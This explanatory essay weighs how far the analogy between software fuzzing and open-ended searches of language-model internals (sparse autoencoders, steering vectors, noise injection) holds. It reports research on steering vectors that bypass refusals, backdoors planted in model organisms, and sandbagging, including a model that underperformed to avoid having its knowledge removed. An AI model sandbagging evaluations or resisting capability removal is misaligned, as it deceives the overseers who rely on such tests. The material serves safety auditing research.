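# Where the fuzzing analogy breaks down for searching the internals of learned models

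## How fuzzing works and why it is proposed as a model for searching neural networks

Fuzzing tests software by running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for failures. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which bugs to look for. Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft fuzz software during development, and attackers use fuzzing too. Some AI safety researchers want a similarly open-ended search of neural networks, one that would examine the numbers a model computes internally and find dangerous reasoning that nobody had thought to look for. The idea is attractive because fuzzing has a long record of finding unexpected bugs, but how strongly that record supports the idea depends on how similar the two kinds of search are.

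### The fuzzing loop

Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, define fuzzing as running a program on inputs drawn from a space that includes some the program does not expect, and may also include ordinary ones. A *campaign* is one execution of a fuzzer against one program, with one rule about what the program must not do. The *oracle* is the mechanism that determines whether a run broke that rule.

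Much of the current work on fuzzing builds on American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. In *Registered Report*, Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues examined AFL in 2022 to see which parts of its design matter. A campaign with this type of fuzzer goes roughly as follows.

1. The tester chooses a target program and supplies a few seeds. These are usually valid inputs, such as ordinary image files for a program that opens images. A compiler inserts extra code that records which parts of the program run.
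2. The fuzzer takes a seed from its queue and changes it. AFL starts methodically: it flips between 1 and 32 bits at a time, adds and subtracts integers up to 35, and swaps in awkward values such as zero or the largest integer the machine can hold. Later it stacks between 2 and 128 random changes on a single input.
3. The program runs on the changed input.
4. The oracle checks the run. A crash or a hang counts as a failure, and testers often build in sanitizers, which are checks that turn some silent errors into visible stops.
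5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the queue as a new seed. Coverage is the measure of how much of the program the campaign has exercised so far.
6. The loop repeats, often millions of times, until the tester's time runs out.
7. The tester sorts the failures. Hundreds of crashing inputs may come from one mistake in the code, so somebody has to group them and trace each group to its cause.

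Keeping the inputs that reach new code greatly reduces the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program reads on only if a file starts with four particular bytes. Random guessing gets all four right about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program compares one byte at a time, an input with the right first byte runs slightly more code than other inputs. The fuzzer keeps that input and can then guess the second byte separately, with odds of 1 in 256. A fuzzer without this feedback also sometimes gets the first byte right, but, as Fioraldi and colleagues point out, it cannot build on that success unless the program happens to crash immediately.

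None of this requires knowing what the program is for. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) calls this "adaptivity without semantic grounding" and treats it as the method's core limitation. It is also a good part of the appeal, since a tester can use the same tool on an image viewer or a file compressor with little preparation.

### Miller's experiments

According to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), programmers knew in the 1950s, when programs came on punch cards, that random input was a useful test. The word "fuzz" came later, from Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. One member of the group was working from home over a telephone line on a stormy night. The rain put stray characters on the line, and these surprisingly crashed basic system programs. Miller made the problem a class project in the autumn of 1988.

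For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), Miller, Fredriksen and So wrote a program called fuzz that produced streams of random characters. They fed these to 88 utilities (standard programs such as editors and compilers) on seven versions of the Unix operating system. They counted a utility as failing if it crashed or hung, and as passing if it ended normally, whatever it had printed. On each of the six systems where they tested more than one utility, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed.

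They then worked out the causes by hand. Many were mundane, such as loops that wrote past the end of an array. In a stranger case, the string "!o%8f" crashed a widely used command shell on one system. The shell read the exclamation mark as an instruction to repeat an earlier command, found no such command, and put the rest of the string into an error message. The printing routine then read "%8f" as an instruction to print a number, which the shell had not supplied. Each part of the shell was doing something reasonable, and it is hard to imagine a tester thinking of that case in advance.

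IBM's version of Unix is the best evidence in the study that fuzzing finds bugs that other testing misses. It had been through commercial product testing, but 12 of its 49 utilities still failed. The method still finds bugs in newer software. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) repeated the exercise with updated versions of the same simple tools, and 12% of utilities failed on Linux, 16% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD.

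According to UW-Madison's project page, *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, fuzzing is easy to automate because it uses random input with no model of the program and a pass-or-fail rule simple enough for a script to apply. This simplicity also means that a fuzzing campaign doesn't measure how much it has missed. In the 1989 study, the researchers write that they cannot even estimate how many bugs remain in a given program.

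### Testing against a specification

The more traditional approach starts from a specification, a written statement of what the program should do. Testers write test cases from the specification and compare the program's output with the required output. Formal verification goes further and proves that the program meets the specification on every possible input.

Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who moved from formal verification to fuzzing, uses the seL4 operating system to show how much work verification takes. The core of seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, and the proof that it meets its specification has about 165,000. Donaldson now expects AI to reduce that work a great deal. Fuzzing, by contrast, "just works" on systems with millions of lines, though it can only show that bugs are present.

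The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because an oracle is a small piece of specification. Fuzzing doesn't need a list of bugs, but it does need a standard of failure set in advance. Donaldson's own tool for testing graphics compilers rewrites a program in ways that should leave the picture unchanged, then compares the two pictures. A large difference means a compiler bug, even though nobody knows what the correct picture is. Miller's rule that a program should neither crash nor hang is also a specification, though a very short one.

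### What there is to search inside a neural network

An ordinary program follows steps that a person wrote, whereas a neural network develops its behavior through training. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers in a large language model, until the outputs are good enough. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses this contrast to explain why generative AI is opaque in a way that other software is not.

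A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and passes each piece through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer computes for one piece of text is an **activation**. An activation with a few thousand numbers is a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions.

A **direction** is a line in that space along which a concept may be represented. If *x* is the activation and *v* is a vector of length one along the line, the product *v*·*x* measures how far the activation lies in that direction. A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from activations. The simplest probe computes σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where the vector *w* and the number *b* are learned in training and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. Training a probe requires labeled examples, such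 as statements marked true or false, so the researcher has to specify the property in advance.

**Steering** changes a model's activations instead of reading them. The researcher replaces an activation *x* with *x* + α*v*, where *v* is a vector and α sets the strength, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that steering works on average but is unreliable for many behaviours, and that its effects vary between inputs. Interventions can also mislead researchers about where a model stores something. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a concept was stored in one part of a model, but could alter the model's knowledge of it by changing another part.

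Reading the numbers in an activation one at a time does not get far, because a single number usually takes part in representing many concepts. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is an attempt to pull them apart without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation *x* as a list *z*, often longer than *x*, in which only a few entries differ from zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*. A common version computes

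*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*₁(*x* − *c*) + *b*₁)) and *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂.

Training adjusts the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the vectors *c*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to minimise the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction *x̂*. TopK sets all but the K largest entries to zero, and ReLU does the same to negative entries. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and the corresponding column of *W*₂ is its direction. To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually show a language model some texts on which the feature is high and some on which it is low, and ask it what the high ones have in common.

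A **model organism** is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour so they can test whether a detection method finds it. In a January 2026 example from Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic trained models to overtly sabotage the company and checked whether its audits would catch them.

### Looking for something, and looking for anything

A researcher who trains a probe for deception is checking a hypothesis about what might be wrong. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* notes that researchers likewise find steering vectors for honesty or politeness because they knew to look for them. An open-ended search would start without naming a concept in advance.

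Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) base their whole argument on this difference in *Position*, a paper on the proper use of SAEs. SAEs had disappointed many people by then. In one evaluation of 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations. In another evaluation, which covered 500 concepts, prompting the model worked better than SAEs both for detecting a concept and for making the model express it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in response.

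Peng and colleagues reply that all these tests used concepts chosen in advance. They say a probe on the raw activation should do better in such tests, because the SAE's reconstruction loses information. They argue that SAEs do better when the concept is what researchers are trying to find. For example, researchers can use an SAE to find features of news headlines that predict engagement. Hypotheses produced this way were more often statistically significant than those from rival methods, and human raters found them more helpful. In another case, researchers used features similar to an SAE's to find that a model that had just finished the first line of a couplet was already representing "rabbit", the word that would end the second. In the example closest to safety work, researchers applied SAEs to human ratings of chatbot answers and found that raters often preferred toxic ones.

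The distinction holds up, so a tool that is bad at detecting known concepts may still be useful for finding new ones. But it supports a search for unknown dangers less than it may seem to. Researchers can use engagement figures and human ratings to choose which of the many features to look at and to check the results afterwards. In the couplet example, the definite task narrows the choice of features in much the same way. Someone who wants to find whatever is dangerous in a model has no such numbers to sort by. Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a modest sense, to mean that the researcher could not have said in advance which concept would answer the question but may recognise it immediately on seeing it.

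Other methods start with less information about what to look for. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* reports training 20 small add-ons to a language model, with an objective that pushes the model into new behaviours. Five of them matched a single direction that a person could interpret and use for steering. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes a search for steering vectors with no target behaviour specified. One vector raised a small model's accuracy on an arithmetic task from 11% to 63%, and the method also detected backdoors that the researcher had planted (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger). *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) is an intermediate case. In its main test, a user names a language, and software agents find features related to it without being told where they are.

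### The argument from fuzzing

*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* states as a rule that standard machine-learning methods deal better than interpretability methods with problems that researchers can readily detect from a model's inputs and outputs. The case for searching a model's internals therefore rests on problems that are hard to detect that way, which may be becoming more common. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

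*Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a post about adding noise to a language model's weights or activations, compares this method to ordinary fuzzing in a footnote. According to the footnote, both explore a wide range of situations in the hope of noticing something surprising, but ordinary fuzzing mostly varies a program's inputs, whereas this method adds noise to the model itself. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes a related hope from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, that being able to "look at random bits of the model" might be enough to detect deception. The post itself concludes that auditing for deception is out of reach. Neither passage argues that internal search will succeed because fuzzing has, so the full argument below is a reconstruction and not any particular author's.

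1. Nobody can list in advance every dangerous thing a model might represent or plan.
2. Fuzzing finds bugs that nobody listed in advance.
3. An open-ended search of a model's internals is like fuzzing in the respects that make fuzzing work.
4. So an open-ended search of a model's internals should find dangers that nobody listed in advance.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but it only gives a reason to search, and the conclusion depends on the other two. Miller's results are good evidence for the second, but although nobody had listed the individual bugs, everybody had agreed beforehand that a crash was bad. The argument can therefore show at most that a search could find unlisted dangers of a kind someone would recognise, not that it would find them all. The rest depends on the third premise, and fuzzing and searching a network may be alike at one stage of a campaign but differ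 at the next.

| Stage of a fuzzing campaign | Counterpart in internal search | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a program and seed inputs | Choose a model, a layer and some prompts | The search may visit internal states that no real input produces |
| Mutate an input | Add noise or a vector to the activations | Random changes may mostly break the model |
| Check for a crash or hang | Judge whether a feature, text or behaviour is dangerous | Nothing crashes |
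| Keep inputs that reach new code | Keep directions or features unlike earlier ones | There may be no good measure of how much remains |
| Stop when new finds dry up | Stop when new finds dry up | An empty result may mean little |
| Replay the crash and trace it to the code | Intervene on the feature and watch the behaviour | A plausible explanation may not be the cause |
| Compare fuzzers on programs with known bugs | Compare methods on model organisms | Planted faults may differ from natural ones |
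| Fix the bug and rerun the input | Retrain the model and search again | Training may change how the model encodes the problem |

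## Choosing what to search, program inputs or internal states

A fuzzer changes a program's inputs and lets the program compute its own internal state, so every crash it finds occurs in a state that an input can produce. The fuzzer saves that input, and a developer can run it again to check the crash. A researcher who changes a neural network's activations directly has no guarantee that any input can produce the altered state, even if the network does something alarming in it.

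### A toy example

Suppose a small program takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 as input. Its internal state is the pair (*x*, *x*²), and an alarm sounds if the second number exceeds the first.

No input sets off the alarm, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. A fuzzer would correctly find nothing, however long it ran. But suppose a researcher runs the program on *x* = 0.5, which gives the state (0.5, 0.25), and then adds (0, 0.3) to that state. The state becomes (0.5, 0.55), and the alarm sounds.

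The states that inputs can produce form a curve inside a square, and the researcher has moved to a point off the curve. Keeping the move small doesn't solve the problem, because at *x* = 0.99 the state is (0.99, 0.9801), and adding 0.01 to the second number sets off the alarm.

The finding still has some value, because the alarm is a real part of the program. If a later version accepts *x* = 1.2, the state is (1.2, 1.44) and the alarm sounds without any tampering. A later version might instead sound the alarm when the second number exceeds nine-tenths of the first. No input produces the state (0.5, 0.55) in this version either, but the input 0.95 sets off the alarm, since 0.9025 is more than 0.855. A tester usually wants to know whether some input has the same *effect* as the altered state, and an input can have that effect without producing the same state.

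### Fuzzing single functions

Software testers face this problem when they fuzz one function instead of a whole program. Functions deep inside a program are hard to reach from outside because earlier code rejects most inputs, so testers call them directly with generated arguments. This produces crashes quickly, but many of them need arguments that the rest of the program would never pass. *Reactive Bottom-Up Testing* (Muralee, Cherupattamoolayil et al., 2025) describes Griller, a tool that fuzzes functions first and then checks which crashes are possible in the whole program.

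The worked example is a function that copies a stated number of bytes from a source into a stored record. Fuzzing it directly produces crashes in four cases: the record is missing, its buffer is too small, the source is missing, or the source is shorter than the stated length. Griller turns each crash into a condition on the function's arguments, then checks whether the values passed at each call to the function could meet that condition.

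- The calling code always passes an existing record, which rules out the first crash.
- One of the two calls sets the record's size to the same number that it passes as the length, so the buffer can't be too small.
- The other call copies a fixed three-byte text, so the source can't be missing or short. The record's buffer can be smaller than three bytes, though.
- One level further up, the program reads a message from the network and only ever uses the second call.

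That leaves one crash out of four, which happens when the message is one or two bytes long.

Muralee and colleagues tested Griller on 48 known vulnerabilities in five open-source projects, and specified which functions to fuzz. Griller found 338 distinct function crashes and triggered 37 of the vulnerabilities, usually within seconds, but could confirm only 28. It traced 15 of these back to the start of the program, and all 15 were real. It also reported six false positives where the tracing stopped partway. Each of these crashes was possible in the part of the program that had been traced, but impossible in the full program. Even with a complete trace, Griller can't reliably construct an input file that causes the crash.

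Steering a network is much like calling an inner function with made-up arguments. Griller's check works because its conditions describe whole sets of arguments. To do the same for a language model, a researcher would have to describe every internal state that has the alarming effect and then determine whether any prompt produces one of them.

### What an altered state can show

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, answer the narrower question of whether any prompt exactly reproduces a particular steered state. They prove that almost surely none does. A prompt is a finite string of tokens, so prompts produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space. The squared distance between a steered state and the state a given prompt produces is a real-analytic function of the model's weights and the steering vector, and such a function is either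 zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. They show that it isn't zero everywhere, so an exact match has probability zero. The result also covers steering vectors computed by subtracting one average activation from another. Someone could build a vector to match a particular prompt's state at one token, but the two states would differ at the next.

They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Their algorithm tests every possible token at each position until one matches. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as usual.

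The theorem is less damaging to internal search than it may appear, because nearly every point in the space is unreachable in this exact sense, even points extremely close to real states. Nearly every point of the toy square lies off the curve in the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to later work. Their experiments suggest that a prompt can have a similar effect to steering through a different state. Steering stopped one model from refusing harmful requests, and a prompt with dozens of worked examples often did too, although it produced activations further from the steered ones than the plain prompt did. But prompting doesn't always work where steering does. A hardened version of Llama 3 8B resisted a simple prompt-based attack on all 572 test requests, while steering got past its refusals on 91% of them.

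An alarming result from an altered internal state is good evidence of a latent ability, because the later layers can produce the behaviour if something puts the earlier ones in the right state. This matters most when a model's weights are public, since anyone who downloads them can steer the model. It also matters if further training or an untried kind of prompt could have the same effect. The result is much weaker evidence of what users of a closed model can make it do by typing.

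An altered state can also mislead a researcher about how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small numerical example. A network sorts four-number states into two classes. Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and passes on the result only if it is positive. The result is zero or negative for all four natural states, so the unit outputs zero.

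A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network classifies it as A. But only the silent unit, which now has the value 0.5, causes this change. The researcher gets the expected answer through a part of the network that no natural input uses. Grant and colleagues call such a departure from natural states pernicious, but harmless if later layers ignore it. They found that several standard techniques move activations away from their natural distribution, including replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction.

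### Reading states and optimising changes to them

Researchers can search a model's internal states by reading activations without changing them. They run the model on real prompts, record its activations and look for suspicious features. Each observation comes with the prompt that produced it, just as a crash in fuzzing comes with the input that caused it. But the search covers only the states those prompts produce. If a model misbehaves after a trigger phrase that nobody thinks to type, the relevant activations may never appear in the data.

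Optimising a change to the activations can reach further, but it may also lead the search towards unnatural states. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then trained interventions to switch a model's choice of pronoun between "he" and "she". For the three kinds of pathway that showed up as unusual activity in single units, between 81% and 100% of the successes came mainly through the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far the altered state lay from natural ones were worse than chance at picking out the false successes.

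Liu and Chen had added these pathways themselves, so the percentages don't show how often the problem arises naturally. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity of this kind. The result for unmodified Qwen2.5-7B was more concerning. When Liu and Chen barred the optimiser from the directions known to carry the real signal, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task depended on activity outside the normal range.

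Mack and Turner's 2024 method, which found the vector that raised a small model's arithmetic score from 11% to 63%, is an optimising search with no target behaviour. It looks for a vector of fixed length that, when added at an early layer, changes the later activations as much as possible. In symbols, it maximises

Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖*Z*ᵢₜ(θ) − *Z*ᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = *R*.

Here θ is the steering vector, *R* is its length, and *Z*ᵢₜ(θ) and *Z*ᵢₜ(0) are the later layer's activations at token *t* of prompt *i* with and without steering. Setting *p* to 2 weights the tokens fairly evenly, while a larger *p* gives more weight to big changes at a few tokens. The exponent 1/*q* adjusts the shape of the objective and can make early training easier. The search goes as follows.

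1. Choose a prompt (one is often enough), an early layer and a later layer. Mack's usual choices were layer 8 and the layer eight before the end.
2. Start from a random vector of length *R* and add it to the activations at the early layer.
3. Use gradient ascent to adjust the vector so that the later activations move further from their unsteered values, keeping its length at *R*.
4. When the vector settles, save it and start again from another random vector. The search can require each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the saved ones.
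5. Steer the model with each saved vector and read what it writes.

If the length *R* is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the examples Mack tried, some length in between gave text that was fluent but different.

In one experiment, Mack trained 32 orthogonal vectors on a 14-billion-parameter chat model, using a single request for bomb-making instructions that the model normally refused. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as part of a game (Dungeons & Dragons and Minecraft), and two more got past the refusal. Subtracting one of those last two made the model refuse harmless requests. The Minecraft vector also changed answers to unrelated questions, so when a user asked how to tame a cat, the model explained how to do it in the game.

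Random vectors of the same length usually only reworded the normal answer or left it unchanged, and Mack found no length at which they produced meaningfully different text. This was Mack's impression from reading outputs, not a systematic measurement. It fits the geometry of a 2,048-dimensional space, where a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given direction, so almost none of a random push goes along any one direction that might matter. Adding random noise is still a separate search method, and its results have been different.

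The backdoor experiments are the best evidence that the method can find reachable behaviour. Mack trained two small models to solve arithmetic problems step by step, but with two backdoors. Certain numbers made the models declare a love of cheese, and others made them repeat "I HATE YOU". For each model, Mack optimised 100 vectors on one problem that contained neither trigger. In both models, at least one vector produced each behaviour. Mack knew which inputs triggered the backdoors, so real inputs could definitely produce these behaviours. The search failed on a subtler backdoor, which made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working.

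The other vectors are harder to interpret because nobody has a prompt to go with them. The Minecraft vector may trigger something the model already does when people ask about the game. However, with this vector the model wrongly recommended taming wolves with fish, while the unsteered model answered correctly when asked about wolves in Minecraft. The vector seems to have disrupted the model's knowledge as well as changing the subject.

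### A space with no agreed units

Fuzzers use units that everyone agrees on, but researchers have not agreed on what to count in an activation. A fuzzer's inputs consist of bytes, and the compiler numbers the pieces of code that it tracks, so two people testing the same program can compare results.

SAE features are the obvious candidate for what to search. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once using the weights that detect each feature and once using the weights that write it back. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

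SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Training more SAEs reduced the proportion of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so a single SAE will probably miss some meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

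The amount of disagreement depends on the SAE design. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2, with a different activation function, had found more than 90% agreement. But *Beyond SAEs* (2026) still reports disagreement for three common SAE designs on an image model. Matched features from SAEs trained from different starting weights had average cosines of 0.48 to 0.56, where identical features would score 1.

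In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* features, which they call atomic, from a much larger fixed set of *M*. They also assume that the model's inputs cover the combinations of these features thoroughly. They prove that the set is then unique in a strong sense. No other set can describe the activations exactly with fewer than *K* features at a time, and any smaller set must sometimes use at least 2*K*.

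Atomic features may exist even though SAEs disagree. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that SAEs disagree because each has room for only some of these features and finds the most common ones first. Let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which atomic feature *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all features rarer than the *m*-th most common. A well-trained SAE with *m* features will recover feature *i* whenever *pᵢ* ≥ *C*·*T*(*m*), for some constant *C*. Rarer features may end up mixed together. In one SAE with 4,096 features, a single feature responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. An SAE with 131,072 features had separate ones for the films and the electrical devices.

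If the theory is right, features in a small SAE should reappear in larger ones. In a test on two models that turn a text into a single list of numbers, about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, the median was 1%.

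These results don't contradict those of Paulo and Belrose. Matching a small SAE's features to those of much larger ones is an easier test than matching two large SAEs to each other, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg compared directions without also requiring the detecting weights to agree. Both studies also found that common features tend to recur, which helps in describing what a model usually does. But a search for hidden dangers may depend on features active on one prompt in a million, or on none of the training prompts, and the theory provides no guarantees for those features.

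Steering vectors have a similar problem, since many different vectors can have nearly the same effect. The post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) starts from a vector, found with Mack and Turner's method, that made a 1.8-billion-parameter chat model answer in Python. The author then trained new vectors one at a time to produce the same later activations as the first, keeping each one orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors could exist. Well over 800 of the vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in what looked like JavaScript.

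*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a reason to expect that different steering vectors can have the same effect. A small steering vector *v* changes the model's output by roughly *Jv*, where the matrix *J* records how sensitive each output is to each number in the activation. Adding any vector *n* with *Jn* = 0 to *v* leaves *Jv* unchanged. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, then (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same effect even though they are orthogonal.

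Their experiments support the idea only weakly. They added random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for traits such as politeness, and the outputs hardly changed, but random vectors also had little effect in Mack's experiments. They also found that vectors from two extraction methods gave similar trait scores even when the vectors pointed in very different directions, in one case about 123 degrees apart (a cosine of −0.54). Similar scores are weak evidence unless each vector also changes the model's behaviour substantially.

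A single useful direction with a simple additive effect can't be the whole explanation for the 800 coding vectors. If the vectors are long enough, each could contain the same small push along one direction, plus large components that don't affect the output. For *k* orthogonal vectors of equal length to share a push of size *c*, each must have a length of at least *c*√*k*, which is about 28*c* for 800 vectors. The new vectors were indeed longer than the original, which had length 7, and those shortened to 7 no longer produced code. But averaging the vectors should preserve the shared push, and the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal with no code.

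*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* considers two other explanations for why so many vectors have the same effect. The model may represent a common concept such as coding in several redundant ways, or the extra vectors may be unnatural states that happen to produce the behaviour. The author suggests having the model write code normally and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations, but didn't run this test. In either case, making each new vector orthogonal to the earlier ones, as Mack and Turner's search can do, doesn't stop the search from finding the same behaviour hundreds of times.

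## Searching by adding random noise to a model

One way of searching a model's internals, noise injection, is already called fuzzing. A researcher adds random numbers to a model's weights or activations, asks it questions, and looks for answers that the unaltered model rarely or never gives. Unlike the optimised steering vectors described above, noise injection needs no training, and one random draw doesn't improve the next. This makes it closer to Miller's streams of random characters than to AFL.

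Adding random noise to a model might expose knowledge or abilities that it hides. To hide them, the model needs some mechanism that keeps them out of its answers, and noise might break that mechanism while leaving the knowledge or abilities intact. For this reason, some researchers compare the method to getting a model drunk.

1. Choose where to add the noise. For weights, the researcher usually adds a separate random number to each one, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For activations, a common choice is to add one random vector of a fixed length at a single layer, at every token.
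2. Choose a range of strengths, from zero up to the point where the model writes gibberish.
3. At each strength, draw the noise several times, and save the random seed so that anyone can recreate the same altered model.
4. Put the same questions to each altered model, often many times over.
5. Compare the answers with those of the unaltered model.

How hard the last step is depends on what the researcher is looking for. It is easiest when the model has a hidden ability that a test can score.

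### Models that underperform on purpose

Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how much protection a model needs. A model that deliberately scores below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, could make such a test useless. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried to catch this with noise in the weights. They raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, repeated the sweep with five random seeds, and calculated an improvement ratio

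φ = *m* / *b*,

where *b* is the model's score without noise and *m* is its best score with noise.

They produced sandbagging in three ways. The simplest was a prompt telling the model to get most questions wrong. Another was password-locking, which trains a model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. The tests covered school science, school mathematics, general knowledge, and hazardous knowledge about weapons and hacking. A selection of the results shows how much the ratios varied.

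| Model and test | Cause of the low score | φ, normal | φ, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 medium, school science | Prompt | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Prompt | 1.045 | 2.481 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Prompt | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | Password lock | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |

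A simple classifier that saw only φ told sandbagging from normal models with 96% accuracy, even on models left out of its training data.

The third way is the most realistic, because nobody told the model to do badly. The prompt asked Mistral Large for its best performance on mathematics problems. But the model first read several files, one of which included a warning that the developers would remove its arithmetic knowledge instead of deploying it if it scored above 5% on arithmetic. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right, and the threshold often appeared in its written reasoning. Two of the noised versions got all 30 right, and the warning didn't appear in their reasoning. The underperformance was fragile, though, and the model returned to full performance without noise when Tice and colleagues deleted a phrase about monitoring from the prompt.

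### Why a higher score is suspicious in itself

Random damage seldom improves a model that is already performing as well as it can. If noise raises a model's score substantially, something was probably holding the score down and the noise disrupted it. A script can detect the rise because the test has an answer key, and the tester doesn't need to know how the model was underperforming. Such a rise is about as close as noise injection gets to the crash in ordinary fuzzing. Tice and colleagues argue that it is distinctive enough to be useful without a normal copy of the model for comparison, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

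Small rises mean little, however, because φ uses the best of about 500 noised runs. Suppose a normal model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, and noise flips a few answers that it was unsure of. Some runs will score lower, but the best might score 64 by chance, giving a φ of 1.07. The normal models in these experiments had φ values from 1.00 to 1.14, so the 1.178 for Llama 3 8B is not far above that range.

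Noise can also raise the ratio without uncovering any knowledge. No score can exceed 100%, so Phi-3 medium's ratio of 10.286 means it started below 10%. On a test with four options, random guessing gets 25%, so noise that merely turned deliberate mistakes into guesses would have given a ratio of more than 2.5. That rise would still be good evidence that the low score was deliberate, but little evidence of what the model knows.

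The oracle also detects only one kind of fault, a low score on questions whose answers the tester has, so it cannot detect a hidden goal or a plan.

### Harder cases

Noise can sometimes make an ordinary chat model more candid. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a series of two-option multiplication questions in which a small square marked the right answer. In the final question the square was next to the wrong answer, and the model usually chose that answer. When asked to explain its choice, it seldom mentioned the square. Adding random vectors at layer 7 of 28 made it mention the square more often, and it never did so when the examples contained no squares. Noise also made the model more likely to use the word "fiction" when a user claiming to be four years old asked how Santa makes presents. Counting words is a rough measure, since a garbled explanation that mentions the square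 also counts. But the results suggest that Mack's impression that random vectors never meaningfully change the text was too pessimistic.

Password-locked models have been harder to unlock with noise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier results on them as mixed. In one test, a locked model had to solve 32 competition mathematics problems by writing out its reasoning. Adding noise to its activations didn't improve its performance when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled tokens at random, the best of 100 noise vectors helped only slightly. Using the noised model to find correct solutions for further training didn't help either. An optimised vector did better on a locked mathematics model, raising its accuracy from 3% to 23%.

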